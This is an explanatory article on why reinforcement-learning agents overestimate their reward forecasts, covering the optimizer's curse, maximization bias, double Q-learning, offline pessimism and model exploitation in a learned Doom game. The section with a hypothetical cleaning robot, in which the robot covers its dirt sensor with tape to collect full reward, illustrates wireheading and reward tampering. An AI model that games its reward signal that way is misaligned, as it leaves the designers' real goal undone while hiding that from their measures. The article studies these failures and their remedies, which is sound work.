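# How an agent that acts on its own reward forecasts can inflate them, and how this relates to wireheading

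## Agents that act on a forecast of reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a single number, the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, mention a robot vacuum cleaner, whose state might be the position of the dirt and the objects in its way.

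Many such agents forecast how much reward each option will bring and choose the option with the highest forecast. But a forecast can rise without anything in the world getting better. The agent may have picked the highest of several noisy estimates, or found a plan that exploits a mistake in its model of the world. Someone else may have pushed the forecast up. Or the reward signal itself may have gone wrong, as in wireheading, where an agent raises its own reward signal directly instead of doing what its designers meant the signal to reward. These cases look much the same to the agent because each produces a high forecast.

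### Reward, return and value

A single reward covers a single step. An agent that cared only about the next one would never cross a clean hallway to reach a dirty kitchen, so designers usually have it maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the effect of different values of γ. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. With γ at 0, the agent considers only the reward for the present step. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.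 On that reading, an agent with γ at 0.95 that takes ten steps a second plans about two seconds ahead.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, defines an agent's policy, its way of behaving, as a mapping from states to actions. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. A function that gives this value for every state is called a value function, written V(s). A related function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A state's value can differ a lot from its reward. For example, an agent rewarded for cleaning gets no reward for reaching the doorway of a filthy room, but the doorway has a high value because the agent can expect reward from cleaning the room.

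An agent receives reward as a number, but nobody observes value directly, so the agent has to estimate it (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the agent already has a correct model of the environment, it can calculate values from that model. Otherwise, it can average the returns from complete runs or adjust its estimates after every step. In practice, "value function" nearly always means a learned estimate of value, which can be wrong.

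### How an agent corrects its forecast

The return has a convenient property: the return from this step equals this step's reward plus γ times the return from the next step. So an agent need not wait until the end of a run to check a forecast. It can make one move and compare the old forecast with the reward it got plus the forecast from where it landed. This is temporal-difference learning, and Murphy gives the rule as

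V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s is the state the agent left, s′ the state it reached, r the reward on the way, and η (eta) a step size that sets how far each correction goes. The quantity in square brackets is the reward prediction error. Suppose the robot's forecast in the hallway was 10. It moves into the kitchen, receives a reward of 2, and its forecast from there is 5. With γ at 0.9, the new evidence comes to 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, which is 3.5 less than the forecast. With η at 0.1 the hallway's value drops by a tenth of that, from 10 to 9.65. If the robot repeats the trip often enough, and nothing else changes, the forecast settles near 6.5.

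But part of that evidence is a forecast. If the kitchen's forecast of 5 is too high, the hallway's forecast will be too high too, and the error will remain until the robot goes on through the kitchen and receives less than 5.

When the reward comes all at once and nothing follows it, the reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, a review of recordings from monkeys, notes that animal learning theory and machine learning share this definition, and that brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons track this error. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a reward better than predicted excites these cells, a fully predicted reward draws no response, and a worse one depresses their firing. If the reward comes late, firing dips at the expected time and rises when the reward arrives.

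*Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* compared the first and last five trials after a change in reward in rats. Of 44 dopamine neurons in the control animals, 13 changed their firing significantly around an unexpected reward and 7 around a missing one. Firing rates cannot fall below zero, which makes negative errors harder to measure and may be part of why fewer neurons showed them. Although only a minority of neurons changed significantly in either case, the whole population shifted in the expected direction, and the shift faded as the rats learned the new arrangement. The signal is therefore largest when a forecast is wrong and shrinks as the forecast improves.

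### Agents with and without a model

Researchers classify agents by what they learn. The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a model-free agent as one that learns directly which actions maximise the expected return. Such an agent may have an accurate Q for every action in the kitchen but no way to predict what the kitchen will look like afterwards. A model-based agent uses its experience mainly to learn a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to actions. It can then simulate a plan before acting, which can reduce the number of real interactions it needs. Murphy points out that model-free methods may need a great many interactions to find a good policy, which is a problem when each one takes time or costs money.

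To score a simulated plan, the agent also needs an estimate of the reward at each imagined step. A reward model is a learned function that predicts this reward from the state or action. The value function predicts the reward from that step on, and planning systems often keep both. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives a reason for this. If the value drops suddenly halfway through an imagined plan, an agent without a reward model cannot tell whether it should expect a reward at that step or whether its values are inconsistent.

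The same essay assumes that such an agent cannot check what reward the true reward function would give for a hypothetical action. The agent learns about the function only by acting and observing the reward it receives, so when it plans, it has only its own estimate, based on what it has learned so far.

One exception is a chess program, which can check for itself whether an imagined position is checkmate because its programmers gave it the rules, whereas a robot in a flat has no such rules to apply. Reward models can also serve a different purpose. It is often hard to write a good reward function by hand, so engineers may train a model on human feedback and use its output as the reward. Any mistake in that model is then an error in the reward signal itself, not in the agent's forecast of it.

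### The decision rule

An agent in state s chooses the action a with the highest Q(s, a). An agent that plans compares whole plans in the same way. It runs each candidate through the world model and adds up the predicted rewards, usually along with the value function's estimate for whatever comes after the last simulated step. It then carries out the plan with the highest total.

Only the order of the estimates matters to an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate, except in one step out of ten, when it acts at random to keep exploring. Murphy gives a table of such an agent's choices between two actions. When it estimates them at 1 and 9, it takes the second 95 per cent of the time, and it does the same at 4.90 and 5.10. If the estimates then shift by 0.15 each, to 5.05 and 4.95, it takes the first 95 per cent of the time. A slight error in a forecast can therefore reverse the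 agent's decision. Softer rules choose almost evenly between close options, but they too favour the one with the higher estimate.

Some agents learn a policy directly and use the value function only in training, as a critic that scores the policy's actions, instead of applying the rule when they act. An inflated forecast affects these agents' behaviour more slowly, by training the policy towards the wrong actions.

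### Three quantities and two gaps

Predicted reward is the agent's own estimate of the reward, now and later, that a plan will bring. Received reward is the signal that actually reaches the agent. Intended value, which the designers care about but none of the equations above include, is how good the outcome is by the standard the designers had in mind.

Textbook reinforcement learning tends to merge the last two. Everitt and colleagues observe that it assumes the designer can assign rewards so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task, and they question this assumption. They separate the intended reward from the observed reward, which is whatever the reward process sends to the agent. The reward process is physical. It typically includes a program that computes the reward and sensors that supply the program's input, and it may include a way for a user to update it. Any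 of these parts can be badly designed or fail.

Two subtractions keep the three quantities apart:

- prediction gap = predicted reward − received reward
- reward gap = received reward − intended value

A positive prediction gap means the forecast was too high. In the simple case where all the reward comes at once, this gap is the reward prediction error with its sign reversed. A positive reward gap means the received reward was higher than the intended value. The sum of the two gaps is predicted reward minus intended value, because received reward cancels. This sum is the forecast's total error from the designers' point of view. A prediction is inflated when predicted reward has risen without a matching rise in intended value, which can happen through either gap.

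Where chance plays a part, even a perfect forecast will miss on single runs, so the prediction gap that matters is the average one. The prediction gap and the reward gap can also offset each other, since an agent that underestimates a faulty signal may forecast the intended value by luck. The reward gap makes sense only if reward and intended value share a scale, which is easy to arrange for square metres of clean floor but hard for most things people want. A reward gap can also arise when the sensor works. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Murphy repeats, a system rewarded for making paperclips turns the whole world into a paperclip factory. Its paperclip count is accurate, but the designers left everything else they cared about out of the reward.

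### A cleaning robot with three plans

A hypothetical robot cleans a flat of 60 square metres, all of it dirty at the start. At the end of each run, the robot drives a last lap while its dirt sensor checks the floor, and it receives one point of reward for every square metre where the sensor detects no dirt. The designers want clean floors, so the intended value is the number of square metres that are actually clean. All the reward comes at the end of a fixed-length run, so discounting can be left out.

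The robot can choose between three plans. It can vacuum slowly, room by room, which works. It can take a fast route, which its world model predicts will work just as well because the robot learned to drive on bare boards. But most of this flat has thick carpet, and the brushes leave dirt in it at that speed. Or the robot can push itself under a low shelf, where a strip of loose tape sticks to the dirt sensor. This has happened by accident before. The covered sensor detected no dirt, so the robot received the full 60 points, and its reward model learned from that.

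| Plan | Predicted reward | Received reward | Intended value | Prediction gap | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum room by room | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the fast route | 60 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 0 |
| Cover the dirt sensor | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The decision rule uses only the first column, where all three forecasts are 60, so it ranks the plans equally. If any one forecast were 61, the robot would carry out that plan, whether the result was a clean flat, a flat less than half clean, or a dirty flat with a taped-over sensor. More computing power for the search would not help, because the search would still compare the same three forecasts. There is nothing odd about the robot's reasoning in the third case, because its forecast for the tape is exactly right.

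The robot now tries each plan once and corrects its forecasts with a step size of one half. The fast route brings 25 where the forecast was 60, an error of −35, so its forecast falls to 42.5 and the robot stops choosing it. A second try would lower the forecast to 33.75. Vacuuming and covering the sensor both produce an error of zero, so their forecasts stay tied at 60. The reward prediction error is the difference between the first two columns, and the third column doesn't affect it. For the robot to learn about the third column, somebody would have to look at the floor and change the reward.

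The robot corrected its forecast for the fast route only because it tried that route. An agent with thousands of possible plans will carry out few of them, so it never checks its forecasts for the rest. Those forecasts also won't all equal 60. Each has some error in it, and an error in a plan's favour makes that plan more likely to come out on top, so the top plan's forecast is more likely than most to be too high.

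## Why the highest forecast is usually too high

An agent can end up with an inflated forecast even if it does nothing to raise it and none of its forecasts is biased upwards. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this for decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if someone repeated the analysis many times, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average. They called this the optimizer's curse.

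### Ten actions worth nothing

Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions, each of which would bring a reward of 0. The agent doesn't know this, and it forecasts each action's reward with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Each forecast is as likely to be too low as too high. But all ten are too low only once in 1,024 times (a half multiplied by itself ten times), so the highest is almost always above 0. A single forecast exceeds 1 about 16 per cent of the time, but at least one of the ten does so about 82 per cent of the time. The agent takes the action with the highest forecast, which averages 1.54, and receives 0, so its average prediction gap is 1.54. If it picked an action at random, the average gap would be 0.

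*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for other numbers of options. The average excess is 0.56 standard deviations of the forecast error for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. It keeps growing as options are added, but more and more slowly, reaching about 2.5 for a hundred options and 3.2 for a thousand. A wider search therefore raises the top forecast even when there is nothing better to find. The excess is also proportional to the size of the errors. If the cleaning robot had ten equally good plans, and its forecasts for them had a standard deviation of 5 square metres, the highest forecast would be 7.7 square metres too high on average.

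A short proof in Ben-Haim's notes shows that none of this depends on the normal distribution. The proof compares the plan the agent chooses with the plan that is truly best. The chosen plan's forecast is at least as high as the best plan's, or the agent would not have chosen it, and its true value is at most the best plan's true value. So the chosen plan's forecast exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best plan's forecast exceeds its own. Which plan is truly best doesn't depend on the forecast errors, so the best plan's error averages zero. The chosen plan's error therefore averages zero or more.

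The excess is largest when the options are equally good, because then only the errors determine which one the agent picks. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the agent picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and its forecast is still 0.54 too high. At two standard deviations the excess is 0.21, and at three it is 0.07. The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in its simulation, so the excess shrinks more slowly as the spacing grows than that paper suggested.

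The average excess also depends on whether the errors are related. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the agent will then choose an overestimated option. If the two errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and the average excess disappears. A robot that misjudges its battery life by the same amount in every plan will therefore be wrong about all of them, but choosing the highest forecast won't add to the error.

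The agent may still have made the best available choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the problem is an overly optimistic estimate of what the choice will bring. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, separates several measures that are easy to confuse. One is the winner's estimate minus its true value, which corresponds to the prediction gap. Another is the winner's estimate minus the value of the truly best option. Regret, the agent's loss from not picking the best option, depends only on which option it picked, not on the forecast. In the example of the ten worthless actions, regret is zero and the prediction gap is 1.54.

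### Shrinking the forecasts

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with a prior, which is a probability distribution for how good such options tend to be. They describe this as "disciplined skepticism". When both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, the adjusted forecast is a weighted average:

adjusted forecast = w × raw forecast + (1 − w) × prior mean, with w = τ / (τ + σ²)

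Here τ is the variance of the true values and σ² is the variance of the error. A noisier forecast has a smaller w, so it moves further towards the prior mean. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

Suppose the ten actions differ in true value, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are as large as before. The highest raw forecast now averages 2.18. With w at one half, the agent shrinks it to 1.09, which equals the chosen action's average true value. The correction works because, among all actions with a raw forecast of 2, the true values average 1. That average is the same whether or not the forecast was the highest of the ten, since the other nine forecasts carry no information about this action.

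Shrinkage can also change which plan the robot chooses. Suppose its plans clean 40 square metres on average, with a standard deviation of 10. It forecasts 50 for a familiar route, with a standard error of 5, and 54 for a new one, with a standard error of 20. The new route has the higher raw forecast, but shrinkage lowers it to 42.8 and the familiar route's to 48, so the robot chooses the familiar route.

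How well shrinkage works depends on the prior. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) argues that shrinkage is needed to reduce the bias from focusing on striking results, but notes that the Bayesian approach relies on a correctly specified prior. If the agent assumes that true values have a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1, then w rises to 0.8 and the agent forecasts 1.74 for actions that bring 1.09. If it assumes a standard deviation of 1 when all ten actions are worth 0, it shrinks 1.54 to 0.77, and half the inflation remains. A prior that is too narrow makes the forecast too low. Smith and Winkler's guarantee holds on average over the cases the prior describes, which may not resemble the cases the agent meets. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from.

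One answer is to estimate them from past results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) does this for experiments at Meta, where staff launch the product changes that test well and then find that the measured benefits were too high. Its method shrinks extreme results less than the simple formula does, to preserve the strongest signals. With τ and σ² both at 1 and a prior mean of 0, the simple formula cuts a result of 10 to 5, while this method cuts it only to about 9.6. That is sensible if huge results usually reflect huge effects. But when an agent searches through thousands of plans, a huge forecast may well be mostly error, and this method would leave most of that error in place.

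Mudd and colleagues also describe a case where even a Bayesian must correct for selection. If a company tests the same change many times and uses only the tests that pass, the ordinary calculation no longer applies. A planner that simulated one plan fifty times and kept only the best score would have the same problem.

### Forecasts trained on forecasts

So far the agent has made a single choice. Gelman's post covers decision trees, in which choices alternate with chance events. If an analyst picks the branch with the higher estimate at each choice and uses those estimates to value the whole tree, the total is systematically too high. Many reinforcement learning agents do something similar at every training step.

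The standard example is Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989. The agent learns Q(s, a) with the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

This resembles the temporal-difference rule, except that the forecast for the next state s′ is the highest forecast among the actions a′ available there. When the robot moves from the hallway to the kitchen, it uses its highest forecast for any action in the kitchen to update its forecast for the hallway. The optimizer's curse applies to that maximum, so the hallway's new forecast tends to be too high. When the robot later enters the hallway from the front door, it trains the front door's forecast on the hallway's inflated one. Researchers call the upward error from taking the maximum "maximization bias". Training one forecast on another, called "bootstrapping", passes the error back from state to state.

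Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the bias can be in a single update. They assumed n actions, with independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. If all the actions are equally good, n random points divide that interval into n + 1 parts that are equal on average. The highest point therefore lies one part below the top, at ε − 2ε/(n + 1), or ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). After discounting, the expected overestimate in one update is

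γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

This is the upper limit on the overestimate. With five equally good actions and ε at 1.5, it is 1 before discounting. The lower limit is zero, which occurs when one action is so much better than the rest that the errors cannot change which action has the highest forecast. Thrun and Schwartz expected the overestimate to be near the upper limit in robot navigation, where many small movements lead to almost equally good places. They expected it to be closer to zero in games, where a player often has only a few good moves.

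Now let b be the average amount that taking the maximum adds at each step, before discounting, and suppose it stays constant. A forecast one step back from a correct one is too high by γb. The next forecast back inherits that error and adds its own:

e₁ = γb

e₂ = γ(e₁ + b) = γb + γ²b

e₃ = γ(e₂ + b) = γb + γ²b + γ³b

Each term is γ times the one before, so in a task with no end the total approaches γb/(1 − γ). If b is 1 and γ is 0.9, the error grows from 0.9 to 1.71 to 2.44 and approaches 9. If γ is 0.99, the limit is 99. The same small bias therefore causes more inflation in an agent that plans further ahead.

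Checking forecasts one step at a time reveals little of this inflation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that adding a constant C to every forecast changes the one-step error by only (1 − γ)C, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and every forecast is 99 too high, the error at each update is about 1.

If every forecast were too high by the same amount, their order would not change and neither would the agent's behaviour. Thrun and Schwartz showed how the bias can change the order. In their analysis, a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing on the way, so correct forecasts fall with distance from the goal, while the accumulated overestimate grows. If b stays at its maximum along the whole path and γ is above 1/(1 + b), the overestimate grows by more than the correct forecast falls, so the robot's forecasts rise with distance from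 the goal. With five actions and ε at only 0.1, this happens when γ is above 0.9375.

They also considered a milder case, in which the robot overestimates only the first of the 60 steps to the goal and has learned the rest correctly. Even then, the robot can be expected to fail unless ε is below 0.0094, less than a hundredth of the reward.

They then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal past an obstacle. With the most successful learning method they tried, the robot failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher. One kind of neural network often made forecasts that were too high by 10 or more, although the robot could never earn more than 1.

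Random rewards can also cause the errors. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt had a Q-learning agent play roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option of walking away with nothing. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the agent should walk away. The agent updated its forecast for every bet in each round, and after 100,000 rounds its forecasts were all between $22.63 and $22.67. When the updates gave more weight to later experience, the forecasts were still around $9.60.

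These forecasts would have come down eventually. Q-learning provably reaches the correct values if the agent stores every Q in a table, tries every action in every state infinitely often and reduces its step size in the right way. But *ADDQ* (2025) derives a lower bound on the overestimate that shrinks only slowly. An agent that uses a neural network instead of a table may never get rid of its errors.

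The agent could average its forecasts over the actions it takes instead of using the highest one, as a method called SARSA does. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) compared SARSA with Q-learning, which uses the highest forecast, by adding random noise with a mean of zero to the forecasts used in each update. Q-learning learned faster, but its forecasts settled above the correct values.

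### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

Van Hasselt's remedy was to stop using the same number to choose an action and to value it. In double Q-learning the agent keeps two sets of forecasts, A and B, and uses each new experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. When it updates A, it finds the action that A ranks highest in the next state but takes that action's value from B:

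Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + η[r + γQ_B(s′, a\*) − Q_A(s, a)]

where a\* is the action with the highest Q_A in s′. The update for B swaps the roles. In the example of the ten worthless actions, A's forecast for its favourite is 1.54 on average. B has errors too, but they had no part in the choice, so B's forecast for the same action averages 0, which is correct.

When the actions differ in value, the method's forecast tends to be too low. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and A's errors lead it to rank the wrong one first 30 per cent of the time. B's forecast for the action A picks will then average 0.7, although the best action is worth 1. Van Hasselt proved that this estimate is never too high on average and is too low whenever A might pick the wrong action.

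In roulette, double Q-learning's forecasts came close to the true values much sooner than Q-learning's. In a small grid world, where each step brought either −12 or +10 at random, its forecasts were hardly more accurate than Q-learning's after 10,000 steps, but the agent earned much more reward. Its errors evidently distorted the ranking of the actions less.

B is useful only so far as its errors are unrelated to A's. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines the same idea in management research, where analysts design a policy with one half of their data and predict its benefits with the other. This removes the effect of random noise, but if both halves lead to models that are wrong in the same way, the second will repeat the first one's mistake. The paper gives examples in which the false gain is arbitrarily large. It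 also includes a simulated programme for assigning refugees to cities in which no assignment could do better than chance. Evaluating a policy the usual way, with a model fitted to past data, gave a predicted rise in employment of about 60 per cent.

### Overestimates in Atari games

Roulette is highly random, so it was unclear whether the bias mattered in large problems with little noise. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) using DQN, a program that had learned to play Atari games from the screen image, with a neural network estimating Q. The games were deterministic, which should have made accurate forecasts easier.

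"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" proves that the highest forecast can be too high even if the errors are not random or independent. Suppose m actions are equally good, and the agent's errors across them add up to zero, with an average squared error of C. The highest forecast must then be too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With five actions and C = 1, that minimum is 0.5, which occurs when four forecasts are 0.5 too high and the fifth is 2 too low. Any source of inaccuracy can cause this, including a network's failure to fit the data.

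To measure the bias, "Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compared DQN's average forecast during training with the discounted rewards that the trained agent actually collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the forecasts rose so high that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale. The agent's scores in those two games fell as the forecasts climbed.

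DQN already kept an older copy of its network to stabilise training. In Double DQN, the researchers had the current network choose the action and the older copy estimate its value. Double DQN's forecasts were much closer to the truth than DQN's. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5 to 114.7. The score in Asterix rose from 70 to 180, but the score in Centipede fell from 63 to 21. DQN had already played Pong perfectly despite a slight overestimate.

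Double DQN still overestimates. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, point out that it trains only one network, so the copy that values the action is an earlier version of the network that chose it. They instead trained two sets of forecasts on each other, as in van Hasselt's original method, using either one network with two outputs or two separate networks. Across 57 Atari games, Double DQN overestimated the most. The two-output version usually overestimated slightly less. The two-network version overestimated far less, and its forecasts were too low in most games. Both versions scored better than Double DQN overall, and the two-output version had a slightly higher median score than the two-network version.

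Another common method, clipped double Q-learning, trains two networks and uses the lower of their values. The economics survey describes the resulting underestimation as the safer error because it avoids a spiral of rising estimates. But *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) found that overestimation helps in some environments and underestimation in others, so its method lets the designer adjust the bias. ADDQ switches between ordinary and double Q-learning depending on how uncertain the forecasts are in each part of the problem.

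*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), which deals with large numbers of actions, reviews many methods for correcting the overestimate. Some average several sets of forecasts, which reduces the bias in proportion to the number of sets. More than thirty years after Thrun and Schwartz, researchers can reduce the overestimate or turn it into an underestimate, but they have no general method that makes the highest forecast accurate.

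### Learning from a fixed record

When an agent can act while it learns, its inflated forecasts lead it to try the actions it overvalues. Van Hasselt notes that this can reduce the overestimates, because the agent picks those actions more often than realistically valued ones and so collects more evidence about them. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't test its forecasts this way. It learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as a log of another robot's runs, and can't act until training is over. Designers use this approach when trial and error would be dangerous or expensive.

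*SMAC* (2026) describes how an agent that learns from a log can inflate its forecasts. When the log records a move from one state to the next, the agent updates its forecast for the first state using the forecast for its best action in the second. That action may never appear in the log, but the network still produces a forecast for it by generalising from other actions. If that forecast is too high, the agent trains the first state's forecast on it. The agent also learns to prefer the action, so it uses the inflated forecast again in later updates.

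In the earlier example of the robot going from the hallway to the kitchen, the reward on the way is 2 and γ is 0.9. Suppose the log contains 100 recordings of the robot sweeping the kitchen, each with a return of 5, and none of it mopping. Mopping would bring only 1, because the mop spreads grease across the floor, but the network forecasts 12. Although the correct forecast for the hallway is still 6.5, the agent trains it towards 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. A robot in a real kitchen would mop once, receive 1 and lower its forecast. The offline agent can't correct the 12 however often it goes through the log, because the log has no data on mopping. More recordings of sweeping would only make the forecast for sweeping more precise.

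The network's forecasts for untried actions may be too low as often as too high, but taking the maximum selects the high ones, which also have the largest errors. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the overestimation to a mismatch between the actions in the data and the actions the agent has come to prefer, and says the problem is hard to solve in the offline setting.

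SMAC lists the main remedies. The designer can train the agent to stay close to the recorded actions, allow only recorded actions in the updates, or use pessimism, which lowers the forecasts for actions outside the data. SMAC cites work by Kumar and colleagues from 2020 for pessimism, but Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested in 1993 that learning programs should predict low values wherever data is sparse.

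*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the pessimistic forecast as the estimated reward, plus the estimated value of what follows, minus a penalty. The penalty is small for actions that occur often in the data and large for those that occur rarely. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that its size should match the uncertainty, so that the result is a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true value is unlikely to fall below. With penalties chosen for illustration, the robot's two options look like this:

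| Action in the kitchen | Times in the log | True value | Forecast | Penalty | Pessimistic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Mop | 0 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 |

The agent now chooses to sweep, and the hallway's forecast becomes 2 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 6.05, slightly below the correct 6.5. Mopping is still overvalued, at 2 instead of 1, but no longer by enough for the agent to choose it. If every penalty is at least as large as the error in its forecast, no pessimistic forecast is too high, including the highest. Shrinkage, by contrast, is meant to make forecasts right on average, which requires a correct prior.

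Pessimism can make the agent miss better actions. Suppose the kitchen has a different floor, on which mopping would bring 9. The log is the same, so the forecasts and penalties are the same, and the agent still sweeps for 5. It misses out on 4 every time, and it will never find out as long as it learns only from the log. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that a pessimistic agent avoids poorly recorded actions even when their true value is high. For agents that can experiment, the usual advice is instead to raise the forecasts of uncertain actions so that the agent tries them and learns. That optimism differs from the inflation at the roulette table, where the agent had already updated its forecast for every bet 100,000 times.

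The designer must also decide how large the penalties should be. If they are too large everywhere, the agent does little more than copy the behaviour in the log. If they are too small for just a few actions, those actions keep their inflated forecasts and are the most likely to be chosen. The agent has to set the penalties using estimates of its own uncertainty, so when it picks the highest pessimistic forecast out of thousands, it tends to pick an action whose uncertainty it has underestimated.

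## Plans that exploit errors in a learned model

In the last section, the errors were mostly random and the agent only picked from a list. A planning agent can also search for plans by trying thousands of variations, keeping the ones with the highest forecasts and varying those again. If its world model produces forecasts that are too high for some kind of situation, the search tends to lead there, because nothing inside the model distinguishes an overestimate from a real improvement.

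Suppose the cleaning robot learned to drive on bare boards at modest speeds, where going faster always cleaned more floor in the time available. Its world model extends that trend to higher speeds and to thick carpet, where it has no data. A planner that raises the speed a little at a time gets a higher forecast each time, until it arrives at the fast route with a forecast of 60 square metres. On the real carpet, the route cleans 25. Averaging fifty simulations of the route would still give 60, because they all use the same faulty model. Researchers use the term model exploitation for behaviour that scores well in a learned world model because the model is wrong, and does worse in reality.

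### An agent trained inside a learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave a well-known early demonstration in *World Models*, using a level of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the agent. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The level counts as solved when the average score over 100 consecutive runs is above 750.

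They first recorded 10,000 runs by an agent that acted at random. One neural network learned to compress each frame of the game into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the agent's action, and to predict whether the agent would die. Together, the networks formed an imitation of the game that another program could play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which describes the experiment, notes that such imitations can also run faster than many of the environments they copy. A very small controller, with 1,088 parameters, then learned to choose actions by playing only in the imitation. An evolutionary algorithm varied the parameters and favoured the versions that survived longest.

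In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that sometimes kept the monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the agent could move in a way that put it out. Neither tactic works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads to states unlike those in the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also received the second network's internal state as an input, and they compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

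The second network predicts a range of possible next frames, and the imitation picks one at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game. The learned game's score serves as the predicted reward and the real game's as the received reward:

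| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

The two controllers with almost perfect scores in the learned game did slightly worse in the real game than an agent that acted at random, which averaged 210.

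At a temperature of 0.10, the learned game almost always produces the most likely continuation, and the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. Almost any policy would get a near-perfect score there, so the gap is weak evidence of the controller's skill at finding errors. Putting out fireballs is better evidence of search, because it requires particular movements.

Higher temperatures helped because they made the fireballs appear and move less predictably. In such a game, a trick that needs one exact response from the model will often fail, while dodging still works. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the controller learned less, although its real scores varied much less from run to run. The added randomness improved the agent even though it made the model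 less realistic. Scores in the learned game were highest at 0.10, so it took tests in the real game to find that 1.15 was better.

### When a wrong model reverses a ranking

Because an agent's choice depends only on the order of its forecasts, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by the order in which a model ranks policies. Let T be the true transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and T′ the learned one. J_T(π) is the expected return of policy π if the environment behaves as T describes. The two models are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

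J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In other words, π is better in reality, but the learned model ranks π′ higher. For the robot, vacuuming room by room is worth 60 and the fast route is worth 25. A model that forecasts 60 and 61 reverses their order. A model that forecasts 60 and 59 overrates the fast route by 34 points but still ranks the two correctly.

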